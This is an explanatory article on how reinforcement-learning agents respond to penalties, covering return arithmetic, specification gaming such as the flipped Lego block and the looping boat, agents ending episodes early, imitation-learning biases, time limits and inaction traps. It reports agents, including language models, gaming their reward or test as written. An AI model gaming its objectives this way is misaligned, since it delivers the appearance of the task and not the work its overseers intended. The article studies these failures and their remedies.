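# Unexpected strategies in agents trained to minimise a penalty

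## How an agent learns from a penalty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, usually called an *agent*, chooses actions and learns by trial and error from numbers that score them. Programmers use it when they can recognise a good result but cannot write down the steps that lead there. They have used it to teach programs to play board games, robots to walk and language models to give answers that people prefer. Rewards and penalties are positive and negative scores on the same scale. Control engineers, who study much the same problem, use costs instead of rewards, as Murphy notes in his survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

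Penalties are an obvious way to train a machine not to cause harm or waste time. They also produce some strange behaviour, because the machine can usually keep its penalty low in ways the designer didn't have in mind.

### The agent and its score

A delivery robot in an office building might earn 20 points for delivering a parcel, lose 1 for every time step, and lose a fixed amount, b, each time it bumps into something. The designer hopes these numbers will produce a robot that delivers promptly and hits nobody, but the training uses only the numbers.

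The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The rule may specify a single action or give each action a probability, such as 0.7 for turning left. One run of the task is an *episode*. It ends at a time limit or in a *terminal state*, which is any state that the designer has decided ends the run, such as the parcel changing hands. The agent receives nothing more after a terminal state, which counts as zero. Some agents learn to end the episode early because zero is better than the penalties they expect if they continue.

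The agent's objective is the *return*, the sum of everything it receives from a given moment to the end of the episode:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward or penalty at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards and penalties. In one of Murphy's examples, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, and the agent does better by reaching it sooner. An unavoidable penalty also counts for less the later it comes, so the agent does better by delaying it.

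When γ is 1, future rewards are not discounted, and the delivery robot's return for a whole episode is 20d − n − bc, where d is 1 if the parcel arrives and 0 otherwise, n is the number of steps, b is the penalty per bump and c is the number of bumps. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses very similar scoring in its small grid puzzles for testing agents. The agent typically earns 50 for reaching a goal square and loses 1 per step, with a limit of 100 steps.

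The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards if it keeps to its policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes reward as the immediate measure of performance and value as the long-run one. A crowded doorway where the robot often gets jostled has poor immediate rewards, but it can still have a high value if the recipient of the parcel sits just behind it.

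### How training changes the policy

If the task is small enough, the agent can keep a table with one estimate for every pair of situation and action. Q-learning, a standard method, corrects one entry of the table after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The entry Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in situation s. The action leads to a reward or penalty r and a new situation s′, and the "max" selects the best next action, a′. The bracket is the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that error the agent corrects in each update.

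*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a classroom tool that displays this sum with its actual numbers at every step. The agent walks a five-by-five grid with a goal worth 10, pits worth −10 that end the episode, and a penalty of 0.1 per step. The default learning rate is 0.3. The first time the agent steps into a pit, the entry for that step drops from 0 to −3. The second time, it drops to −5.1, and further falls would take it towards −10. Long before that, the step ranks below its alternatives and the agent takes it only by accident. The value of the square beside the pit need not fall, since the formula uses only the best action available from there.

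A robot with a camera meets far more situations than any table can hold, so a neural network stores the policy instead. The network is a long chain of multiplications and additions with adjustable multipliers, its weights. Sensor readings go in at one end, and a probability for each action comes out at the other. In the family of methods called policy gradient, the agent runs some episodes, and the training program then compares the return that followed each action with the return the agent could have expected at that point. A common version of the update is

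θ ← θ + α (Gₜ − V(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where θ stands for all the weights together, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the network gave to the action taken, V(sₜ) is the estimated value of the situation, and the ∇ term is the direction in which to nudge the weights to make that action more probable. If things went better than expected, the difference in the first bracket is positive and the action becomes more likely. If they went worse, it becomes less likely. Training repeats this step a great many times.

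The policy changes according to the gap between the actual return and the agent's estimate, so a penalty has no fixed effect on behaviour. A return of −30 strengthens the action that preceded it if the estimate was −50. A penalty that applies equally to every available action favours none of them, however large it is. A designer who treats a penalty as a simple prohibition will misjudge what the agent learns from it.

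A penalty is "pain-like" only in that it follows certain events and the agent learns to reduce it, as animals learn to reduce pain. The term does not imply that the agent feels anything, and neither formula depends on whether it does.

Both methods learn only from what the agent tries, so the agent needs *exploration*, which means taking actions that do not currently look best to find out what they lead to. Jueng's agent picks a random action 30 per cent of the time by default. Other designers add an exploration bonus, a small extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Penalties make exploration harder, because the delivery robot has to try out routes to find a good one, and it collects bumps as it does so. When an estimate is too high, the agent acts on it and the results bring it down, but an estimate that is too low can last because the agent stops taking the action that would have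 raised it.

### Specification gaming

Sometimes an agent learns very well and the result is still useless. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title term for behaviour that meets an objective as written without achieving what the designer intended. In one of its examples, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting and placing the block is fairly difficult, so the arm flipped it over instead, which put the bottom face on top and earned the reward.

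Krakovna and colleagues attribute the problem to the task description, not the learning algorithm. The reward depended on the height of the block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block. A better algorithm can make things worse, because a weaker one might never have found the loophole. Unexpected strategies can also be good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the game. That move differs from the flipped block in whether it achieved what the designers wanted, which the agent's score does not record.

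Leike and colleagues made this difference measurable. Each of their puzzles has two scoring functions. The agent receives the reward function, R, but not the performance function, R*, which measures what the designer wants. They call a puzzle a specification problem if the two functions differ, and a robustness problem if they match but the agent faces some added difficulty. They trained two learning algorithms of the time on every puzzle for a million steps. With some tuning, both learned to score well on R, but on the specification puzzles both scored poorly on R*. The researchers expected this because neither algorithm had any way to detect the difference between R and R*.

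For the delivery robot, R is the three numbers. R* also includes everything the designer didn't think to write down, such as the fact that a robot parked in a cupboard is useless.

### Best policy or local optimum

When a penalised agent behaves oddly, it often has not found a loophole. Policy-gradient training improves the policy by small adjustments, and Murphy notes that in theory it converges to a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves, although a quite different policy may be far better. For example, a delivery robot may learn to stay near its charging dock because every short trip into the corridor incurs penalties for a few steps and perhaps a bump, and earns nothing. Only a complete delivery would earn a reward, and learning to make one would take more than a small change to the policy.

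*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, calls it a "reward-result gap" when the reward is right but the agent still behaves wrongly. It lists many causes, including rewards that are too rare or the wrong size, training that stalls because of badly chosen settings, and too little exploration. For example, in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) put a small, avoidable penalty on wrong steps in a maze with an invisible path. The penalty did not change the best policy, but without an exploration bonus, every type of agent they trained ended with a success rate of zero.

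Jueng's grid shows how alike the two failures can look. Suppose a student changes the pit from a cost of 10 to a *reward* of 5. The agent now walks into a pit, in ten training runs out of ten. That looks like a textbook loophole, but the sums disagree. The nearest pit is four steps away and the goal eight. With a discount factor of 0.95 and the charge of 0.1 per step, the route to the pit is worth

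0.95³ × 5 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 4.0

and the same calculation for the goal gives 6.38. The agent is losing out under the very reward the student wrote. It goes to the pit because the pit is closer and ends the episode, so the goal's higher reward rarely finds its way into the table.

When the pit's reward is set to 20, the route there is worth 16.86 and the goal is still worth 6.38, so the agent again walks into a pit ten times out of ten. This time the agent is choosing correctly, and the reward needs fixing. Walking into the pit becomes the better choice at a pit reward of about 7.77. The behaviour on the grid looks the same on either side of that number, and Jueng admits to having first misread the milder case as "reward hacking", a common near-synonym for specification gaming. A pit with a positive reward is not a penalty, but the same test applies to penalties because they go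 into the same sum as rewards.

Researchers can test whether a trained agent follows the best policy by computing that policy and comparing the two. This takes a moment on 25 squares but is infeasible for a robot with a camera in a real building. In that case, they can write a simple policy by hand, or have a person steer the robot, and score the result with the same rewards. A better score than the trained agent's shows that the agent was not following the best policy, but failing to beat the agent doesn't show that it was, because a better policy may exist that nobody has thought of. The scoring has to match in every detail, including the discount factor and the time limit, because these are also part of the objective. They can differ between the task and the training without anyone giving it much thought. For example, the puzzles of Leike and colleagues had no discounting, while the agents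 trained on them discounted at 0.99 per step.

The right repair depends on the cause of the odd behaviour. If the behaviour is the best policy under the penalty as written, more training and better exploration will only lead the agent to it more reliably, so the designer has to change the numbers in the penalty or what they measure. If the agent is stuck in a local optimum, the numbers may be fine, and an exploration bonus, human demonstrations or easier starting positions can help it find a better policy. For example, the designer of the delivery robot might see it parked by its dock, decide that the bump penalty is too harsh and reduce it. If the robot was only stuck in a local optimum, it may well start moving, but it will bump into people more often than it would have with the original penalty and better training.

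The two faults can also occur together, and fixing one can cause the other. Extra rewards meant to help an agent learn can also change which policy is best. Krakovna and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which the designers rewarded the agent for hitting green blocks along the course, to guide it towards the finish. The agent learned to go round in circles hitting the same blocks, which was the best policy under that reward.

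## Ending the episode to stop the penalty

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step changes the undiscounted return of an N-step episode by cN. If every episode lasts exactly N steps, the return of every policy changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. For example, a robot that has to patrol a corridor for exactly 50 steps should learn the same route whether c is −1, 0 or 1. The same is true with discounting, where the return of every policy changes by c(1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹).

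The argument fails when the agent can affect N, the number of steps in an episode. The constant is then added more times in a long episode than in a short one, and the reward after the episode ends is zero whatever the constant is.

The delivery robot from the earlier example gets 20 points for a delivery and loses 1 point per step, with no discounting. The recipient is 25 steps away, and the time limit is 50 steps. A staircase is 2 steps away, and falling down it ends the episode. The table gives the robot's return under three ways of scoring.

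| What the robot does | Lose 1 per step | Add 2 to every step | Lose 1 per step up to step 50, even after the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls at step 2 | −2 | 2 | −50 |
| Delivers at step 25 | −5 | 45 | −30 |
| Delivers at step 50 | −30 | 70 | −30 |
| Wanders until the limit | −50 | 50 | −50 |

Under the original scoring, the robot does best by throwing itself down the stairs. The delivery earns 20 points, but it takes 23 more steps than the fall, which adds a penalty of 23 points.

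Adding 2 to the reward for every step makes falling the worst option, but it also rewards delay, so the robot now does best by carrying the parcel around and handing it over at the last moment, step 50. A smaller addition would have worked. Delivering promptly beats falling if the addition, c, is above 3/23, or about 0.13, and it beats delaying as long as each step still carries a penalty. The remaining penalty per step therefore has to be above zero and below about 0.87. The upper limit depends on how far away the recipient is. If the recipient moves to an office 42 steps away, the penalty has to be below 0.5.

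In the last column, the penalty continues after the episode ends. Falling no longer reduces it, so delivery scores higher. But the robot no longer has a reason to hurry, because the time penalty is again constant, at 50 for every episode. A designer who wants speed could stop the penalty after a delivery and continue it after a fall. Prompt delivery would then score −5, late delivery −30 and falling −50. This is equivalent to a one-off penalty of 48 for falling at step 2, although anything above 3 would make prompt delivery the better choice.

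### Death as a reward of zero

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version of this result. Their subject is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent that no computer could actually run, and some relatives of it. After each action the agent receives an observation and a reward, together called a percept. Normally the probabilities of all the possible next percepts add up to 1. Martin and colleagues allow them to add up to less, and interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies:

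L = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

Here h is the history so far, a is the action just taken, and ν(e | h, a) is the probability of receiving percept e next. If those probabilities add up to 0.9, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of dying, which means only that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions.

They first show that, for an agent that maximises its expected return, dying has the same value as entering a permanent state with zero reward. That value is zero because there are no further rewards to add up, so nobody has to choose the number or program any idea of death into the agent.

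An action that leads to certain, immediate death has a value of 0. If no reward is negative and some available action has a nonzero value, that action must be worth more than 0, so the agent avoids death. If every reward is negative, every action that keeps the agent alive is worth less than 0, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Shifting the rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0 therefore makes death the best possible outcome instead of the worst.

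This surprised the researchers because such a shift is harmless under the usual theory. That theory assumes the probabilities add up to 1, so the agent always receives another percept. The designer can make the shift harmless again by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with all the others, as in the last column of the robot's table up to step 50.

The theorems rest on strong assumptions: the agent knows the true environment and computes the best policy exactly, the fatal action kills it immediately and with certainty, and all rewards are on one side of zero. Neither theorem covers the delivery robot, which can lose 1 or gain 20, so the designer has to calculate whether ending the episode gives it a higher expected return.

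Martin and colleagues warn that agents people can really build may behave differently. One difference appears in their analysis of AIXI, which has to learn about its environment. Whenever AIXI survives a risk, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe, because only its own death could show otherwise and it can't learn from that. In the long run, its estimate of the danger falls to zero along the path it actually takes, whatever the true danger. By contrast, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can learn from experience that ending the episode stops the penalty, because the training program restarts it after every fall, perhaps thousands of times, and updates the policy from the fall as from any other step.

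The researchers also tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that a powerful agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. They add that such an agent would itself be a hazard, and that a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard to design.

### The wolves and the boulder

*The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, by Jeff Ding in ChinAI, summarises an AI Era article about a simulation in which wolves had to catch sheep. A wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a boulder and lost 0.1 for every second that passed. After 20,000 training iterations, the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep. They had learned to run into the boulder, which killed them and stopped the time penalty. The story went viral on the Chinese internet, and many people on the social network Weibo identified with the wolf because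 of their own burnout.

Hitting the boulder carries the same penalty as ten seconds of hunting. A wolf that hunts for a minute loses 6 points if it catches nothing and ends up with 4 if it catches a single sheep. If a hunt takes a minute whether or not it succeeds, it beats an immediate crash only when the wolf succeeds more than half the time. A wolf early in training succeeds less often than that, so it scores higher on average by crashing immediately.

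Hitting the boulder was not the best policy, though. One of the designers, who goes by Sdust, said in a video that the main problem was too little training. When the team trained the wolves for longer, they improved and eventually learned to catch sheep. ChinAI calls the system "misspecified", but if the designers left the rewards alone, as the account suggests, catching sheep had always earned a higher reward and hitting the boulder was a local optimum. The evidence for this is weak. It is one designer's explanation, reported second-hand, and the account doesn't include the time limit for the hunt or the number of training runs that went wrong.

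The delivery robot could get stuck in the same way even with a sensible penalty. Suppose the designer lowers the penalty to 0.5 per step, which makes prompt delivery the best policy. Falling now scores −1, prompt delivery 7.5 and wandering until the limit −25. A robot that delivers promptly in a fraction q of its attempts and wanders the rest of the time can expect 7.5q − 25(1 − q). This is better than falling only if q is above about 0.74. Until the robot is that good, falling scores better on average than trying to deliver, and if it falls every time it gets no practice at delivering. More training with enough exploration might fix this, as it seems to have done for the wolves.

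### Rewards learned from an expert

Agents also end episodes early when nobody has written a penalty. In imitation learning, the designer supplies recordings of an expert instead of a reward. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network, the *discriminator*, learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. Its output, D, is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, and the agent's reward rises with D. Two common reward formulas are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative and therefore penalises every step.

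Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show how much it matters with an example that has only three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. The discriminator gives the step backwards a reward of about 0, because the expert never takes it. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so D is 1/2 and the always-positive formula gives about 0.30, using logarithms to base 10. The step to the goal is half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is about 0.48. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two routes are worth

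expert: 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.48 ≈ 0.77

agent: 0.30 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.30 + 0.99³ × 0.48 ≈ 1.06

The agent scores higher than the expert it is supposed to copy. The detour would score lower only if the reward for going from 1 to 2 were less than about 2 per cent of the reward for reaching the goal, but it is 63 per cent.

A reward that is always positive gives the agent an incentive to prolong the episode, while one that is always negative gives it an incentive to end the episode. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call these effects *survival bias* and *termination bias*.

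Kostrikov and colleagues measured the effect of the bias alone. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every step, so the agent received the same positive reward whatever it did and learned nothing from any expert. The agent controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in episodes that ended if the robot got into a bad pose, so it could keep collecting the reward only by staying upright. It still scored around 1,000, which was about a third of the expert's score and better than an agent that had learned to copy the expert's actions directly.

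The same formula failed completely on a simulated robot arm that had to reach for a block or push one block next to another. The arm could earn more reward by hovering than by finishing the task. People had recorded 600 demonstrations with a virtual-reality headset and controller.

To remove the bias, Kostrikov and colleagues let the discriminator set the value of the ending. They add an "ended" state after the last step, marked by an extra input, to both the expert's recordings and the agent's. The discriminator then gives this state a reward, rₑ, as it does for any other. Since the agent stays there forever, the final step of an episode is worth

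r + γrₑ / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99, even a reward of −0.1 for the ended state lowers the value of ending by 9.9. If the expert almost never falls and the agent keeps falling, the discriminator learns that the ended state is typical of the agent, and falling is penalised. If the expert ends each episode quickly by finishing the task, ending is rewarded. With this change, the arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

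The method has a weakness when an episode can end in several ways, because every ending leads to the same ended state. Jena and colleagues tested this on five small grid puzzles. In *Empty* and *DoorKey*, reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode early. In *GoToDoor*, opening any of four doors ends it, but only opening the red door counts as success. *RedBlueDoors* ends when the agent opens the blue door, even if it hasn't opened the red one first, as it should. *DistShift* ends when the agent reaches the goal or enters lava. They also tried what they call a neutral reward, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when D is above 0.5 and negative below it.

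| Success rate (%), Jena and colleagues | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always negative | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Always negative, untrained discriminator | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
| Learned reward for the ended state | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Neutral | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

The agents with an always-positive reward ran every episode to the time limit. With an untrained discriminator and the negative formula, each step incurs the same fixed penalty, so the agent learns only to end the episode. In *Empty*, reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode early, so the agent succeeds every time without having seen an expert. In *GoToDoor*, it goes to the nearest door, which is red about a quarter of the time. Jena and colleagues give 25 per cent for this case in their text and 38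 per cent in their table. The learned reward for the ended state does no better in *GoToDoor*, at 26 per cent.

These experiments are small, with three training runs per method and 20 recorded episodes per run. Jena and colleagues also built their own version of Kostrikov and colleagues' method with a different learning algorithm, so the original might have done better.

They argue that under the neutral reward an agent gains nothing by going in circles, since each wrong step loses as much reward as a right one gains, or by stopping early, since it misses the positive rewards further along the expert's path. The proof assumes a perfect discriminator and compares the expert's path with others that follow it almost to the end, which a beginner can't do. Kostrikov and colleagues had already pointed out that an untrained agent is easy to recognise, so D is low and this same formula gives mostly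 negative rewards at the start. Agents commonly respond by ending the episode early.

Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, found the same kind of failure on a wider set of tasks. Scores were scaled so that 1 roughly matches the expert. Agents trained with the neutral reward scored about 0 on three simulated walking and hopping bodies (Ant, Hopper and Walker2d), 0.32 on BipedalWalker, 0.91 on Reacher and 1.1 on HalfCheetah. Agents trained with the always-negative reward scored almost the same, except on BipedalWalker, where they scored 0.02. Agents trained with the always-positive reward scored above 0.9 on all six tasks.

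In the standard versions of these tasks, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d end the episode when the body falls or leaves its permitted range, while HalfCheetah and Reacher always run to the time limit. The negative and neutral rewards worked in the two tasks where the agent could not shorten the episode, as one would expect from the arithmetic of the added constant. The learning algorithm also matters, since the neutral reward did very well on BipedalWalker when Wang switched to a different algorithm.

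Wang concludes that termination bias is much more common than survival bias in control tasks like these. But a walking robot has to stay upright to do its job, so a reward for surviving encourages the right behaviour. With the same reward, the robot arm and nearly all of the grid agents achieved nothing. A designer still has to know whether a long episode is good or bad before choosing the formula.

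### When the clock ends the episode

Training programs also cut episodes short to give the agent more varied experience, stopping a run after a few hundred steps and restarting it somewhere else. If the program records the cut-off as a terminal state, it assigns zero value to everything afterwards, even though the task would have continued.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, separate limits that belong to the task from limits that exist only in training. For a limit that exists only in training, they change the target towards which the program corrects its estimate of a state's value:

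target = r, if the task itself has ended

target = r + γV(s′), otherwise, including when the clock has run out

When the clock runs out, the estimate V(s′) stands in for the part of the task that the agent never got to see.

With penalties, recording a time limit as a real ending makes bad situations look better than they are. If a robot is stuck in a corridor and loses 1 per step indefinitely, its situation is worth −1/(1 − 0.99), or −100, with a discount factor of 0.99. But if the program stops each run after 50 steps and records an ending, each step seems to have a 1 in 50 chance of ending the run, because the robot can't see the clock. Its estimate then settles at −1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.98), or about −34, so being stuck looks only about a third as bad as it is.

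If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can wait without penalty or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1, and every step in the trap gives a penalty of 1. The best policy is to wait until the final step and then jump, because the episode ends before any penalty is applied. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left can't learn this, and does best by never jumping. If the time limit exists only in training, learning to jump at the last step is harmful, because the agent will incur the penalties once it is in use.

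Something similar happened in Hopper. An agent with a 300-step limit and a clock among its inputs learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This gained it some distance, and the episode ended before the fall could reduce its reward. In another experiment, the agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps, but the program still counted the value of what would have come after the limit. That agent learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

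Correcting the time limit would not keep the delivery robot off the stairs. A fall really does end the task, so the program correctly counts nothing after it, and the designer still has to set a penalty for falling.

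## Standing still and avoiding all contact

A penalty for falling would keep a delivery robot off the stairs, but the robot might still stay parked at its dock, because on its first trips it bumps into things and delivers nothing.

### Penalties before the first reward

Suppose a robot hand earns 1 point for pressing a block hard enough and incurs a penalty for rough contact. At first it moves almost at random, so only one contact in 50 earns the reward, and the average penalty is 0.2 per contact. A contact is therefore worth 1/50 − 0.2 = −0.18 on average, while keeping still is worth 0. A practised press might earn the reward every time with a penalty of only 0.1, for a total of 0.9, but the hand has never made one.

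An episode with a contact usually returns less than the agent's estimate, so the update makes the movements that led to the contact less likely. An episode without contact returns 0, which is slightly above the estimate, so the update makes standing still more likely. As contacts become rarer, the estimate rises to 0. From then on, an episode without contact returns exactly the estimated value, so the update leaves the policy unchanged.

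As the hand learns to avoid contact, it quickly runs short of new evidence about what contact can earn. If half of all episodes include a contact at first, and training halves that share after every 20 contacts, the first 20 contacts take 40 episodes and the next 20 take 80. The tenth set of 20 takes 20,480. After almost 41,000 episodes, the hand has made 200 contacts and earned about four rewards, which is very little to learn a skill from.

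The same thing can happen to agents that keep no estimate of value. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) train language models on tasks such as system administration by comparing several attempts at the same task. If every attempt fails, the outcome rewards are equal and cancel out. Only the penalties then differ, so the update favours whichever attempt broke the fewest rules, and an attempt that does nothing breaks none. Li and Shi call this the "inaction trap". When they trained on the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run. Doing nothing was then the best policy, since no reward was available for anything else.

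### A robot hand penalised for impact

Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem with a five-fingered robot hand, first in simulation and then in the laboratory. They wanted the hand to be gentle, so they penalised impact, which they defined as any increase in force from one time step to the next:

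m = max(0, fₜ₊₁ − fₜ)

penalty = −m / (1 + e^(−2(m − 2)))

Here f is the force on a fingertip in newtons, and the hand's total penalty is the sum over its fingertips. The second formula gives small impacts almost no penalty, because a hand must touch an object to move it. The penalty is about 0.02 for an increase of 0.5 newtons, 1 for an increase of 2 newtons, and 4.99 for an increase of 5 newtons.

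The task was to press a block with more than 5 newtons, which earned 1 point and ended the episode. Going from no force to 5 newtons in a single step scores about −4 after the penalty. Building up the same force in ten steps of 0.5 newtons brings penalties of 0.24 in total and scores 0.76, ignoring discounting. The hand acts 20 times a second, so the ten steps take only half a second. A gentle press is therefore clearly better than no contact, and the penalty as written is sound.

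Agents trained without the penalty learned the task quickly, but with hard impacts. When the penalty was included, agents learned to touch nothing, because they were penalised for contact before they had discovered how to earn the reward. Huang and colleagues identify this policy as a local optimum, which is consistent with the sums above.

Their remedy was to reward the agent for curiosity about the penalty itself. Alongside the agent they trained five neural networks to predict the penalty that each action would bring. The agent received a bonus, the "surprise", when the actual penalty was one that the networks had considered unlikely. A bonus for surprise alone would have encouraged violent impacts wherever the predictions were poor, so Huang and colleagues blended it with the penalty:

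signal = a × surprise + (1 − a) × penalty

The weight a is close to 1 for mild penalties and close to 0 for severe ones. The agent therefore receives mostly the curiosity bonus for a light touch, but still receives almost the full penalty for a hard blow. The bonus applies only when the penalty is not zero, so the agent must touch something to get it.

For comparison, other agents received a more general curiosity bonus, for surprise about the hand's next joint positions, speeds and touch readings. With no task and no penalty, agents with this bonus produced peak impacts of 5 to 15 newtons per run. Adding the penalty brought the peaks below 5 newtons with either bonus. But the agents with the general bonus mostly explored unusual hand positions and touched little, while the agents rewarded for surprise about the penalty touched the block often and gently.

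The same difference appeared in simulations of the pressing task. Agents with general curiosity stayed stuck avoiding contact, while those with curiosity about the penalty learned as quickly as agents with no penalty and pressed more gently.

Huang and colleagues then made the block fragile. An impact above 3 newtons broke it and ended the episode with a reward of −0.5, while success now earned 5. This time the agents *without* the impact penalty failed to learn the task. They broke the block a few times and then avoided it, because their rewards were the same for a light touch and a slightly harder one. The impact penalty helped here because it is graded, so gentler contact scores better even when the attempt fails. Agents with curiosity about the penalty again learned fastest.

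Training on the real hand, which pressed a foam block, lasted 25,000 steps instead of 500,000. The agents with curiosity about the penalty learned the simple task, and they learned the fragile one more consistently than the other agents. The agents with general curiosity struggled even with the simple task.

These experiments used one block and a short press, with five training runs per method in simulation and three on the real hand. Huang and colleagues plot learning curves instead of giving success rates, and they did not compare their method with a plain bonus for touching the block. Since their curiosity bonus is available only during contact, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from curiosity and how much from rewarding touch.

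### The hot-stove effect

An agent can also give up on an option because of bad luck. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes the "hot stove effect", a bias against options that at first seem worse than they are. The name refers to a cat that has burned itself on a hot stove and will never jump on any stove again, so it gets no more information about cold ones. Fujikawa uses the same image in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*. Denrell and March were writing about organisations and individuals, but their argument applies to any learner that repeats what has worked.

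Suppose contact gives a reward of +2 with probability 0.7 and −4 with probability 0.3, while avoiding contact gives 0. Contact averages 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = +0.2, so a learner should keep making contact. But if the learner stops for good as soon as its running average falls below zero, it will eventually stop with probability 6/7, or about 86 per cent.

To see why, imagine a learner that never stops, and count its total in units of 2 points. Each contact adds 1 unit with probability 0.7 or removes 2 with probability 0.3, for an average gain of 0.1. After 1,000 contacts the total is near 100, and about 700 of the contacts were gains. Because the total rises only one unit at a time, exactly one gain takes it above each of the 100 levels for the last time. So after about 100 of the 700 gains, or one in seven, the total never drops below the level that gain reached. These proportions become exact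 as the number of contacts grows.

The outcomes after a gain don't depend on those before it, so a new learner at zero has the same 1 in 7 chance that its total will never fall below its starting point. The other 6 in 7 learners give up, usually early. Of all learners, 30 per cent lose 4 points on the first contact, and another 21 per cent gain 2 and then lose 4. Learners with a lucky start keep making contact and find out what it is really worth.

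Real learners seldom stop so completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains even if a bad first impression only reduces the number of further tries. In his example, the true average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The learner tries an option twice, then ten more times if the first average was positive but only once more if it was negative. Ten more results shrink a first average of +1 to an expected 1/6, while one more result shrinks a first average of −1 only to an expected −2/3. Over all learners, the final average is −0.141, and about 59 per cent of learners end up below zero. The bias grows with the spread of the results, which puts risky options at a disadvantage, and it disappears as the number of tries grows.

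Denrell shows that even learners who use Bayes' rule and account for sample size can be affected. Their beliefs are correct on average, but under common assumptions most of them still underestimate the option.

The robot hand needs a different remedy from a learner caught in the hot-stove effect. In the gamble, contact is worth +0.2 whoever tries it, so a learner that gave up only needed more tries. An untrained hand loses points on average when it makes contact, and more random contacts would only confirm this. Its estimate is correct for its current skill but doesn't reflect what contact would be worth after practice.

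### Atari games and walking robots

In the Atari game *Pitfall!*, a player runs through a jungle looking for 32 treasures worth 2,000 to 5,000 points each. Holes and rolling logs take points away, and a beginner hits many of them before finding any treasure, so standing still, which scores zero, is better at first than exploring. Many early agents also clipped every change in score to +1 or −1, so touching a log counted as much as finding a treasure. For years, agents trained without human demonstrations collected almost no treasure. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set, including *Pitfall!*. It used novelty bonuses and a range of policies, from cautious to highly exploratory, and trained on billions of frames of play. That much training is practical in a video game but not on a physical robot, which would wear out.

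Walking robots can also learn to stand still, because designers penalise many aspects of their movement, such as effort and jerkiness. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that its four-legged robot could ignore the reward for following a commanded speed and stand still, which kept several penalties low. In *Distributed Soft Actor-Critic with Multivariate Reward Representation and Knowledge Distillation* (2019), agents controlling a simulated body would not move early in training until the designers added a bonus for pelvis speed.

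A more recent case shows how hard it can be to tell a local optimum from a bad specification. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to lift one leg by copying a reference motion. The humanoid kept both feet on the ground, which avoids the large penalty for falling. Bora tried seven changes to the rewards, the starting conditions and the exploration, but none produced a one-legged stance. It turned out that the reference motion put the body's centre of mass 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot. Any robot that followed it would have fallen, so no amount of exploration could have helped.

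Bora then corrected the reference by adding a 20-degree lean, but a policy that had to discover the lean from its rewards leaned by only 1 to 3 degrees. When Bora fed the corrected motion directly to the joints, the foot stayed off the ground for the whole movement without any learned correction. The robot looked much the same in both failures, although the cause had shifted from the specification to the learning. The evidence comes from a single simulated robot.

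### Freezing in a crowd

A robot can also stop moving without having learned to. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot problem" in navigation through dense crowds. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the route planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) notes that a usable path typically exists.

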